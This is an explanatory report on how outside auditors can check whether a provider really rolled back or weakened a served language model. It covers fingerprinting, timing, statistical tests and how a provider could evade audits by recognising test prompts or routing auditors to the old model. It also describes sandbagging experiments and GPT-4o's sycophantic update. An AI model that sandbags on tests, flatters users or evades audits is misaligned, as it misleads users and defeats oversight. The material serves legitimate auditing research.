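Services that hide a model's reasoning may still bill for the tokens it uses. If the average falls from 2,000 to 500 reasoning tokens on the same tasks at the same settings, the provider has probably reduced the reasoning effort, as Anthropic did when it lowered the default in its coding tool. The tasks have to be the same because harder ones need more reasoning. Fewer tokens don't necessarily mean less capability, since a better-trained model may reach the same answer in fewer steps.

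Token counts are hard to check because the provider does the counting. Some endpoints in Bruckner's study ignored the setting for turning reasoning off, and Bruckner says the hidden work behind some one-word answers can't be verified.

Response times offer a rough check on reported token counts. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, recovered the number of output tokens from response times, even over the internet from a popular closed model. If visible and hidden tokens are both generated at 50 per second, 2,000 reasoning tokens should delay the first visible word by about 40 seconds, and 500 by about ten. A provider that reports 500 reasoning tokens but takes 40 seconds to show the first word may still be generating 2,000, though a busy server could also explain the wait.

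Persistently fast replies are better evidence of reduced effort than slow replies are of full effort. Any provider can add a pause, but fitting 2,000 tokens of reasoning into two seconds would take far faster hardware or several reasoning attempts running in parallel. Under-reporting token counts also costs the provider money if it bills by the token, although a company trying to fake reduced effort might accept the loss.

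### Signatures in the output probabilities

The final layer of a language model turns a list of $d$ numbers, called the hidden state, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In symbols,

$$z = W h,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ is a fixed table of weights and $z$ is the list of scores. The width $d$ is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may exceed 100,000 tokens, so the scores can't vary independently.

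A model with only three tokens and a width of two shows why. Suppose the score of token A is the first number in the hidden state, the score of B is the second, and the score of C is their sum, whatever the prompt. Someone who sees enough score lists will notice that only two of the three scores vary freely, which reveals the width. The formula for C also helps identify the model, because another model of the same width might score C as A plus twice B.

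In 2024, two groups whose first authors were Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson applied this idea to real services. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The investigator collects score lists from a number of prompts greater than the model's width and counts the independent directions in them. Few services returned the whole list, so the researchers used logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers a chosen token's score. Lowering one token's score by 1 makes every other token slightly more likely. For example, if the lowered token had a probability of 10 percent and the top token had 50 percent, the top token's probability rises to 53.4 percent. The investigator can calculate the hidden 10 percent from that rise, then repeat the process for other tokens.

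Ellis and colleagues write that most providers now return only the log probability of the chosen token and no longer allow logit bias. In October 2025, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta wrote in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that OpenAI's interfaces still allowed logit bias. An auditor therefore has to check what each endpoint supports.

Ellis and colleagues' method, NightVision, can estimate the width even under the tighter restrictions. It uses strange prompts that make the model choose tokens almost at random. After enough repetitions, the same few thousand tokens have appeared under every prompt, and the auditor can analyze the smaller table of their log probabilities. Across 32 open models, the average error was 23 percent, and the estimate was exact for four. By also using the delay before the first token, NightVision estimated the number of layers and the total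 size to within about 53 percent for models above three billion weights. But it needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost over $200,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Even then, the auditor would have only a rough estimate of the model's size, which may be the same for the old and new versions.

The 2025 paper by Finlayson and colleagues describes a much sharper signature. Just before the final layer, nearly all current models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere. The final layer stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions, whose shape depends on the layer's weights. To check an output, the investigator reverses the stretching and tests whether the result lies on the sphere.

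Finlayson and colleagues tried this on four open models and on the second-to-last saved version of one of them, Olmo 2. The true source was always several orders of magnitude closer than the others, even when the alternative was the other Olmo 2 version. No text-based test described so far can distinguish such similar models using a single step of output. However, a fine-tuned copy would keep the signature if its final layer stayed the same.

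The signature is also hard for an outsider to forge, because the time needed to work out an ellipse from a model's outputs grows with the sixth power of the model's width. Finlayson and colleagues did this for a tiny model with a width of 64. At a width of 4,096, the same calculation would take about 69 billion times as long. This difficulty also keeps the auditor from using the signature on a closed model, because checking an output requires the final layer's weights and log probabilities for thousands of tokens. In practice the provider would have to supply both.

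### How cheaply a provider can change each signal

The table runs from the signal that is cheapest to change without changing the model to the most expensive.

| Signal | How the provider could change it | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Reported token counts | Edit the number | Almost none, apart from lost revenue if the count falls |
| Slower replies | Add a pause or use larger batches | Little or none, though customers may complain |
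| Where a reply stops at a token limit | Count the output with the old version's tokenizer | Some software work |
| Faster replies | Use faster hardware, smaller batches or speculative decoding | Extra hardware or engineering |
| Full log probabilities | Run the old model alongside the new one and report the old model's values | Roughly the cost of serving both models |

Faking log probabilities is expensive, but a provider can simply refuse to return them, as many already do. A provider that returned the old model's values with the new model's text would also risk getting caught. If the endpoint reports a 30 percent probability for "three" but picks it in 60 percent of several hundred identical requests at a temperature of 1, the probabilities and the text can't both come from the same model under the stated settings.

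## Measuring whether capability has fallen

The fingerprints described so far can show that a provider changed its model, but not whether the model became worse at useful work. A different model may be just as capable as the one it replaced, and the same weights may do worse with less reasoning or under a stricter wrapper. To find out whether capability has fallen, an auditor has to test the endpoint on tasks and grade its answers.

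In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) show that a change in answers is only loosely tied to a loss of ability. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 test items, served it in several other ways, and counted the items on which its answer flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

| What changed | Items that flipped | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same test run again) | 1.3% | None detected |
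| Different processors | 2.7% | None detected |
| Weights and calculations at 8 bits | 8.7% | None detected |
| Attention and its stored data at 8 bits | 9.0% | −0.8 points |
| Weights at 4 bits | 12.6% | −1.7 points |

The two 8-bit versions flipped almost the same share of items, but only one lost accuracy. In the other, the new mistakes and new correct answers roughly cancelled out. Accuracy can also drop sharply for reasons other than the weights. A 4-bit copy of the larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7 percent, compared with 57.2 percent for the original. A bug in the serving software apparently caused much of that drop, since the same copy did far better in a spot check with a different program.

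### What a throttling claim has to specify

An auditor cannot test a statement such as "we have reduced our model's capabilities" because it does not specify the domain, the size of the reduction, the settings, the users or the duration. A testable version would be: "From 1 November to 30 April, our public endpoint will solve at most 60 percent of programming tasks of a stated kind, down from 70 percent, for every customer and at every reasoning setting."

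A provider could make a model worse at one kind of work and leave the rest alone, and an average over many subjects can hide that drop. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend checking the largest drop in any single subject as well as the pooled result.

A claim that capability has fallen should state the test settings, because it can be true at one setting and false at another. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked one GPT-4 snapshot whether numbers were prime. It was right 59.6 percent of the time when asked only for the answer, and 84.0 percent when told to reason step by step. A throttling claim should therefore be tested at the highest reasoning effort a customer can select, since customers can get around a lower default by changing the setting.

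The users and the duration determine how much testing the auditor has to do, because each test covers only one endpoint at one time.

### Running the same tasks before and after

The tasks should be unpublished. If the questions and answers are online, a model may have learned them in training, and its score then partly measures memory. In a talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed this problem, known as contamination, among the three hardest in testing language models. An auditor can't avoid it completely, because sending a task to an endpoint also gives it to the provider, who may train later models on it.

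As with the other baseline prompts, the auditor should send each task several times and keep the conditions the same for the old version and today's endpoint, including the time limit, token limit and number of attempts. Access to tools also has to match, since a model that can search the web or run code may solve problems it would otherwise fail. The auditor should also record the reasoning effort requested and use the token counts and delays described earlier as a rough check that the provider honored it.

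If a language model grades the answers, an update to that grader could also change the scores. An auditor who kept the full text of the old answers can have the same grader mark both sets on the same day.

As with the earlier tests, the auditor should first confirm that the comparison shows no fall between two samples from the same unchanged model, and that it detects a known difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes both checks.

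### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the old score is 70 percent and the auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall, with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If the two periods use separate, independent sets of tasks, the number needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates before and after. The constant 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and 0.84 from the 80 percent power.

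For a fall from 70 to 60 percent, the bracket is 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45 and the squared difference is 0.01, so the auditor needs about 353 tasks per period. For a fall from 70 to 67 percent, the bracket hardly changes but the squared difference is only 0.0009, so the auditor needs about 3,755 tasks per period. Published comparisons often don't account for the number of tasks needed. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, reanalyzed one public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

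Detecting a fall also takes fewer tasks than confirming its size. If the auditor uses 353 tasks per period and the score falls by ten points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. The company has reduced the model's capability, but perhaps by only a third as much as it promised. Narrowing the margin to three points either way would take about 1,920 tasks per period.

Using the same tasks in both periods makes the test much more efficient, because pairing removes the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. The test counts only the tasks whose result changed. Suppose the old version solved 140 of 200 tasks and today's endpoint solves 130, with 15 tasks going from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. If ability had not changed, each of these 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The probability that at least 15 would go from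 right to wrong is about 0.021, so the auditor can conclude that performance fell. Treating the two scores as independent would give a p-value of about 0.14, which is too high to support that conclusion. Kübler and colleagues recommend this method, a one-sided form of McNemar's test (1947). On a suite of about 20,000 tasks, it detected a fall of only 0.3 points.

For paired tasks, the sample-size formula becomes

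$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[b + c - (b-c)^2\right]}{(b-c)^2},$$

where $b$ is the share of tasks that go from right to wrong and $c$ is the share that go from wrong to right. If 10 percent of tasks flip and the score falls by three points, $b$ is 6.5 percent and $c$ is 3.5 percent. The auditor then needs about 860 tasks instead of 3,755. The saving is smaller when more tasks flip, as they usually do when a provider replaces one model with another.

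Random variation in the answers also causes flips, which is why repeated runs help. In a 198-question example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the smallest difference the test could reliably detect fell from 13.2 points with one answer per question from each model to 7.5 with ten. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that this variation was usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 problems, pairing and averaging reduced the difference needed for a significant result from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

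Ten attempts at each of 50 tasks provide much less information about performance across a subject than one attempt at each of 500. Lowering the temperature isn't a good substitute for repetition because, as Miller points out, it changes the model's behavior and can make the score less precise.

An auditor who treats related tasks as independent will be overconfident. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. If the reported error is half its true size, a test designed to raise false alarms 5 percent of the time will raise them about a third of the time.

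### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In summer 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared its March and June snapshots. In two results that became famous, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, and the share of its programs that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent. Newspapers asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Zou was more careful. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, he said it was very hard to tell in general whether the models had improved or declined.

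Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had mistaken changed behavior for lost capability. They made two main objections, both to the first version of the paper:

- The test of mathematics contained only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They judged both versions equally bad at the task.
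- The test of programming checked whether the whole reply would run as it stood. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

The revised paper settles the programming dispute in the critics' favor. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the extra text, they found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June. The test had only 50 problems, so the improvement could be partly luck, but the results don't support the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

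The dispute over prime numbers is harder to settle. The revised test used 500 primes and 500 composites, so giving the same answer every time would score 50 percent. The March version scored 84.0 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that both versions were equally bad. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95 percent of composites have a factor below 30. A model that identified those composites and called everything else prime would score about 97 percent on the revised test and zero on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites.

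The March version could therefore do something useful that the June version did not do with the same prompt. This does not establish whether the June version had lost the ability. It did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a slightly different prompt would have brought out the ability, but they didn't demonstrate this for prime numbers.

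Formatting can also produce a false gain. On questions that required several Wikipedia searches, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2 to 37.8 percent between March and June, at least partly because the March version often wrote replies in a format the surrounding software couldn't read. An auditor should therefore score an answer's content separately from its format, and try more than one prompt before reporting a loss.

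Both sides agreed that the behavior had changed substantially and that such changes can break a customer's software. This may be as bad for the customer as a real loss of ability, but a rival government that wants to know whether a company has given up a dangerous capability needs to distinguish changed behavior from lost ability.

### Why complaints are weak evidence

Users' complaints aren't a reliable substitute for this testing, because people's standards change as well as models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question and compare two anonymous models' answers. Visitors can choose either answer, call a tie or vote that both are bad.

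The study covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent overall and, for the same pair of models, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

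A change in who was voting can't explain all of this, because the trend also appeared among returning voters. New voters' first votes also became more negative, by 1.25 points for each month later they joined. The rise persisted when Chen, Zheng and Zhu allowed for the language and difficulty of the questions, changes to the website and possible changes in how providers served the models. They think the most likely explanation is that better models had raised people's expectations.

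The records contain no question or answer text, so the controls may have missed a shift toward harder questions. The study identified returning voters by network address, which several people can share. It also ends in August 2024, and nobody knows whether standards have kept rising at that rate. If they have, an unchanged model's share of "both are bad" votes would rise by about ten points in six months.

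Complaints after an announced rollback are therefore poor evidence that the company carried it out. Users would probably grow less satisfied even with an unchanged model, and the announcement may lead them to look for faults. Complaints can still give an auditor a reason to start testing, and some are justified. According to *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026), an opinion piece by the founder of a hardware company, complaints about Anthropic's coding tool led Anthropic to investigate and disclose the lower reasoning default mentioned earlier.

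Human judgments are more useful with a fixed point of comparison. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used other pairs of unchanged models to estimate the monthly drift, then subtracted it from each model's results. This reduced the average trend for 18 frequently judged models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. In a rollback audit, the simplest way to hold old and new answers to the same standard is to show people a saved answer from the spring beside today's answer to the same question, without labels, and ask which is better.

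### What success and failure can prove

A correct answer to a hard problem shows that the model can solve it, provided that the model didn't guess, find the answer online or remember it from training. A failure is weaker evidence of what the model can do, because a model that can solve the problem may still misread the prompt, stop reasoning too early or follow an instruction in the wrapper to refuse.

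Because of this asymmetry, an auditor can refute a false throttling claim much more easily than confirm a true one. Suppose a company says that its endpoint now solves at most 20 percent of a certain kind of task, but it solves nine out of 20 in an audit. If the claim were true, a result that good would occur only about once in 100 audits. If the endpoint solves two out of 20, the result is consistent with the company's claim, but also with a strong model whose reasoning has been turned down.

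The most informative tasks for detecting a relabelled model are those that the new version solved reliably and the old version failed on every attempt. As with fingerprint questions, the auditor should choose these tasks using one batch of attempts and check them on another. If the endpoint now solves most of them under the same conditions, the old version is very unlikely to be producing the answers on its own.

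A failed test is even less conclusive when someone may want the model to fail. Researchers have made models score below their real ability on tests, a practice called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. One team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two that sandbagged on some tests and three that did not. A second team had to tell them apart.

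After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. Although they could inspect the models' internals, they had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, the two methods also available to outsiders. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

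The experiment involved only one team of auditors and ten models, so it can't provide a general detection rate. Five of the models were simpler ones used in a practice round, where black-box methods mostly worked but still missed one underperforming model. Further training brought out the full ability of every underperforming model, even with a single worked example. But it also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove deception. An outsider testing a closed endpoint usually can't train the model.

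An auditor can reduce this problem by measuring the old version's ability while it is still the company's main product and the company wants it to perform well. If the company later announces that it has restored that version, and other tests support the claim, the earlier score is a better guide to the model's ability than any low score collected after the announcement.

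## How far the tests hold when the provider wants to mislead

An auditor with good records from the spring still has to assume that the provider answers test requests the same way it answers everyone else's. A company faking a rollback has reason to answer them differently. Most of the research assumes a seller who wants to save money, but this company wants to keep a stronger model in use than it admits and may be willing to pay extra to hide it.

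Bruckner, for example, assumes a provider that minimizes its serving costs while avoiding detection. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) do not look for changes in temperature or reasoning effort, because such changes earn a reseller nothing extra when customers pay by the token. These assumptions are sensible for resellers but too narrow for a rollback audit, since turning down the current model's reasoning is one way to make it pass for the old one.

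### Why the provider need not imitate anything

Bruckner argues that no provider can profitably imitate a model on every short question, because matching its answers to arbitrary prompts is "tantamount to running" it. This protects a buyer from a cheaper substitute, since a reseller who doesn't pay for the expensive model will get some of the answers wrong.

A company that owns both versions can serve the old model wherever someone is testing and the new one everywhere else. The auditor's samples then match perfectly because they came from the old model. The extra cost is keeping the old version on enough servers to handle the tests, which is small for a company that recently served it to everybody.

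The argument still helps in one case, where the company answers every public request as the old model would. Customers would then have lost the newer model's abilities whatever weights were running, even if the company still used the newer model privately. An auditor therefore needs to know how well the tested requests represent all the others.

### The case for hardware evidence

Cai and colleagues compared the main methods available in early 2025 and asked what a dishonest provider could do about each.

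| Method | Result | What undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | About 50 percent accuracy, no better than guessing, at separating quantized copies from originals | Quantization alone |
| Asking the model its name | A family and a developer at best | A system prompt, or special treatment of known questions |
| MMD equality test | Some power on large models, little on small ones | Mixing in a minority of altered replies |
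| Benchmark scores | Quantized copies usually scored about the same | Special treatment of known questions, or an undisclosed temperature |
| Exact comparison at a temperature of zero | No commercial service's replies exactly matched local ones over 100 prompts | Ordinary server differences |
| Log probabilities | Sensitive to small changes in the weights | Withholding them, or returning genuine ones only to suspected auditors |

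The experiment on mixed serving used large Llama models and their 8-bit copies. Once a fifth of the replies came from the copy, the equality test's power fell to about 0.05, no higher than its false-positive rate. Cai and colleagues did not measure selective serving, but their argument about it is hard to fault. If the genuine model answers every question that the provider recognizes as a test, no analysis of those answers can expose the other model.

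One group of researchers concluded that no software method available to users could reliably catch a determined provider. They favored trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that can prove which code and weights are running inside them, so the evidence doesn't depend on which questions an auditor asks. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced throughput by less than 3 percent and delayed the first token by about 16 percent. However, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to agree to install the system.

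Later work has weakened the conclusion on random mixing. IRIS, the audit that Zhang and colleagues propose, prompts a service for random numbers or strings and checks for replies that the claimed model seldom gives. They used saved replies from 17 models to simulate a service that diverted 30 percent of its requests. With 80 requests, IRIS detected the diversion 85 percent of the time and had a false-positive rate of 1.7 percent. That result covers 218 of 272 pairs of models. Many of the 54 pairs left out were close relatives, as two successive versions usually are. IRIS also does not remove the objection about selective serving.

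### The case for ordinary-looking requests

Zhu and colleagues make their rank-based test hard to detect by drawing its single-use prompts from requests that real people sent to ChatGPT. If a provider can't tell these prompts from normal use, it must either serve the old model to nearly everyone, as it promised, or risk exposure. Avoiding detection would therefore cost the provider almost as much as keeping its promise. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried the method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

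Some tests are easier to detect than their designers hoped. Bruckner describes one-word questions as indistinguishable from normal traffic and recommends using new wording for each audit. But in *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) trained a simple text classifier on several families of test questions, including requests for random numbers and questions about identity. It flagged 98 percent of the test questions and only 1 percent of real users' requests.

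At those rates, a provider could send nearly every test to the old model while sending only 1 percent of its customers' requests there. Out of 250 test requests, about five would reach the new model, too few for most of the tests described so far to detect it. The classifier was much worse at recognizing factual questions of the kind used in KBF. It caught none of them before it was given an example, and 40 percent after it was given one.

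### How many requests a small diversion requires

Even requests that nobody can recognize have a limit, and a short calculation gives it. Suppose another model answers a share $f$ of requests, chosen at random, and the auditor can recognize each such answer without error. The chance that one request goes to the claimed model is $1-f$, and the chance that all $n$ requests do is $(1-f)^n$. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one diverted answer, this has to fall to 0.05, so

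$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}.$$

| Share of requests diverted | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.03% | 9,985 |

On a service that handles ten million requests a day, 0.03 percent is still 3,000 requests. By the same formula, if 299 random requests produce no diverted answer, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that less than about 1 percent of requests are diverted, but not that none are.

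Real tests need more requests because some replies don't show which model produced them. If only a fraction $q$ of the new model's replies are distinctive enough to identify it, $fq$ replaces $f$ in the formula. With 1 percent of requests diverted and one in ten of the new model's replies distinctive, the auditor needs 2,995 requests instead of 299. To keep the false-positive rate of the whole audit at 5 percent, the old model can give such a reply only about once in 60,000 requests.

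Few text-only tests come near that. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses verifiable computation rather than text alone, and allows one false alarm in 100,000 requests. At that setting, it detected more than 40 percent of the answers from a substituted model, but as few as 1.3 percent from an 8-bit copy.

The number of replies needed grows much faster when no single reply is revealing and the two models differ only in how often they give each answer. In the earlier example of picking a number from one to ten, the auditor needed about 640 replies from each side to detect that a tenth of requests were being diverted. If a hundredth were diverted, the auditor would need about 56,000 from each side.

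Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of requests needed grows in proportion to $1/f$, where $f$ is the fraction of requests diverted, when some replies are distinctive enough, and to $1/f^2$ when they aren't. For typical pairs of clearly different commercial models, the growth was close to $1/f$. With about 64 requests, the test ranked a service that diverted 5 percent of requests above an honest one 95 percent of the time. When the service diverted 40 percent, eight requests were enough to do the same. Two successive versions of one model are probably closer to the $1/f^2$ case, though nobody seems to have measured this for a large closed model.

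### Diversion by topic or customer

All of these figures assume that the provider diverts requests at random. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a threat model in which the provider can also route requests by prompt, service tier, system load, or how likely they are to be part of an audit. The share of the auditor's requests that gets diverted can then be quite different from the share for everyone else.

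Suppose a company keeps the new model for 20 large customers who account for 30 percent of its traffic. For an auditor with a newly opened account, $f$ is zero rather than 0.3, so no number of requests will produce a diverted answer. Tests that estimate the diverted share, as KBF does when the substitute is known and the share is constant, have the same limitation. An estimate of zero would be correct for the auditor's account but would not show which model the 20 customers receive.

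An auditor has a better chance of detecting diversion by topic. If the company uses the new model only for questions about computer security, and these make up 1 percent of a general sample, the auditor needs hundreds of requests to be reasonably sure of including one. But an auditor who suspects this can test security questions as a separate group, in which $f$ is close to 1. It makes sense to test each subject where the company has most to gain from keeping the stronger model, and to report a separate result for each. Diversion by customer has no equivalent remedy, because the auditor can't easily become a different customer.

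### Changes in the middle of a conversation

The provider can also change models partway through a conversation. Nearly all the tests described so far send single questions. If the old model answered the first few turns of every conversation and the new one took over afterwards, those tests would reach only the old model.

Tian studied resellers that switch to a cheaper substitute partway through a conversation. In an eight-turn conversation, the claimed model wrote the first four replies and the substitute wrote the fifth. Tian tested whether a classifier could detect that a different model had written the fifth reply, and compared this with conversations that the substitute had written from the start.

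| Claimed model | Substitute | Detected in its own conversation | Detected after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% |

The substitute picks up the style of the replies earlier in the conversation. When Tian had a third model restate those replies in its own words, much of the effect disappeared. When the earlier replies were in a third model's style, the substitute's answer moved toward that style instead. Retraining the classifier on such conversations helped with DeepSeek, which was in the training data, but not with MiniMax, which wasn't. An auditor who doesn't know which model the company might be hiding therefore can't rely on retraining.

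Requests for random numbers still exposed every substitute after the change, but they also flagged genuine models, because a long conversation changes a genuine model's answers too. At the start of a conversation, Gemma-3-27B gave 3 as its random digit 94 percent of the time. Late in a long one, it gave 7 77 percent of the time. With a threshold set on fresh conversations, the test flagged the genuine Gemma in every long session and the genuine Claude Sonnet in 28 percent of them. Model Equality Testing, used in the same way, rejected each of the nine genuine models at least 55 percent of the time. KBF held up best. A reduced version that kept KBF's own decision rule flagged 3 percent of sessions with genuine models and 97 percent of substitutes.

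Tian's remedy, called LINEUP, compares a reply only with replies to the same conversation.

1. At each turn under audit, the auditor sends the conversation so far to a trusted copy of the claimed model, usually four times.
2. A scoring program rates how much each of the five replies resembles the claimed model's writing.
3. As in the rank-based test, the auditor turns the suspect reply's rank into a number $u$ between 0 and 1, here with low values for replies unlike the claimed model's.
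4. Over $k$ turns, the auditor adds up the evidence as $-2\sum \ln u$ and rejects the claim if the total is too large to be chance.

For example, a reply that ranks last in three of four turns and second to last in the other might give values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. The total is 16.8, which exceeds the four-turn cutoff of 15.5 at a threshold of 0.05, so the auditor rejects the claim. One turn is never enough for a reliable verdict, because with four comparison replies the test can then detect at most a quarter of substitutes.

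In tests on six pairs of claimed and substitute models, involving Claude Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol, LINEUP wrongly rejected 5.6 percent of sessions that used the claimed model and detected 81 percent of substituted ones after four turns. The 16 comparison replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. LINEUP was much less effective against partial substitution. In tests on open models, when a quarter of the later turns were sent to a substitute at random, it detected about 35 percent of sessions after eight turns.

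These are good results for checking a reseller, since the auditor can get comparison replies from the model's developer. In a rollback audit, the developer is the suspect, so LINEUP works only if somebody else still serves the old version or the weights are public. Otherwise, the auditor could save some half-finished conversations while the old model is still available, with several of its next replies to each, and send the same conversations to the endpoint later. The conversation history would then match, but the comparison replies could be months old. When Tian collected the comparison replies two to four days late, the test rejected three of 24 honest Sonnet sessions, and a gap of several months could well cause more false rejections.

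Other work in 2026 showed that one model can be made to imitate another's fingerprint, so an auditor should treat a match as evidence of identity, not proof.

### Making an audit harder to anticipate

A company that knows how its regulators search can make their results misleading. Meta, for example, runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then gave a false picture of how well Meta was filtering scams in general.

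The auditor's first defense is fresh prompts, which can come from the private set recorded in the baseline. Each prompt loses much of its value once the auditor has sent it to the endpoint, so a long series of audits needs many prompts.

Hidden checks are another defense. Godinot and colleagues studied audits of simple yes-or-no classifiers, in which the auditor mixes in $k$ questions whose honest answers are already known. If the provider falsifies $m$ of $n$ answers, and each check has a probability $q$ of going unrecognized, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

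$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k.$$

If the provider falsifies 20 of 400 answers and the tester runs 30 checks, the chance of catching at least one falsified answer is 79 percent when the provider recognizes none of the checks and 53 percent when it recognizes half.

A language model's answers vary at random, so one changed reply proves nothing. An auditor can instead send identical prompts from a declared audit account and from several ordinary accounts, then test whether the two sets of replies come from the same distribution. A clear difference suggests that the provider is treating the auditor specially, and the test doesn't require a sample of the old version. The auditor should first run the same test among the ordinary accounts to check that their replies match, since region and service tier can also change the replies.

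Tests also have to be unannounced. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) provides guarantees that hold only if the owner commits to a model before learning the audit questions. The owner of a public endpoint can switch models at any time, including just before an announced inspection. Random test dates are better, and the earlier formula applies to them too. If the owner serves the new model on one day in ten, an auditor who tests on 29 random days has a 95 percent chance of testing it at least once.

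If a company may be sending different customers to different models, the best evidence comes from the customers themselves. They can send the auditor's prompts from their own accounts, or agree to share saved requests and replies with private material removed. The calculation then counts customers instead of requests. If the company secretly gives 2 percent of its customers the stronger model, a randomly chosen panel of 149 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But volunteers aren't a random sample, and customers who benefit from the secret access have little reason to take part. If the company favors only three customers out of 10,000, the auditor would have to recruit about 6,300 customers for the same chance of including even one of the three.

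## How past rollbacks, downgrades and substitutions came to light

Companies have rolled back, redirected and weakened models in public use several times since 2025. Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from the companies. Resellers are the only exception. They rarely explain anything, and statistical tests have supplied most of the evidence about them.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

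OpenAI announced the rollback of GPT-4o four days after it finished releasing the faulty update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began moving ChatGPT users to the new version on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

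Users had already complained in large numbers that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI's own checks had missed the problem. Its automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update.

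The complaints were better evidence than most because people could point to particular replies. A fingerprint test could have detected a change but would not have shown that the new version was too agreeable.

A test could have helped more with dating the changes, provided the auditor sampled ChatGPT itself. OpenAI describes the update as a change to ChatGPT, so an auditor who sampled a dated snapshot through the developer endpoint might have found nothing. Hourly samples from ChatGPT would have shown, in less than a week, the old version, a mixture during the release, the new version, the new version with a different system prompt, another mixture and then the old version again. If OpenAI moved requests over at random, the service would already have been much closer to the old version halfway through the rollback than at the start, and an auditor with a loose tolerance could have declared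 the rollback complete too early.

An auditor with a tight tolerance could have made the opposite mistake and rejected a genuine rollback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, lists changes to system prompts among its further remedies. If the restored version ran with new instructions, its outputs might have differed enough from the earlier version's to fail the check.

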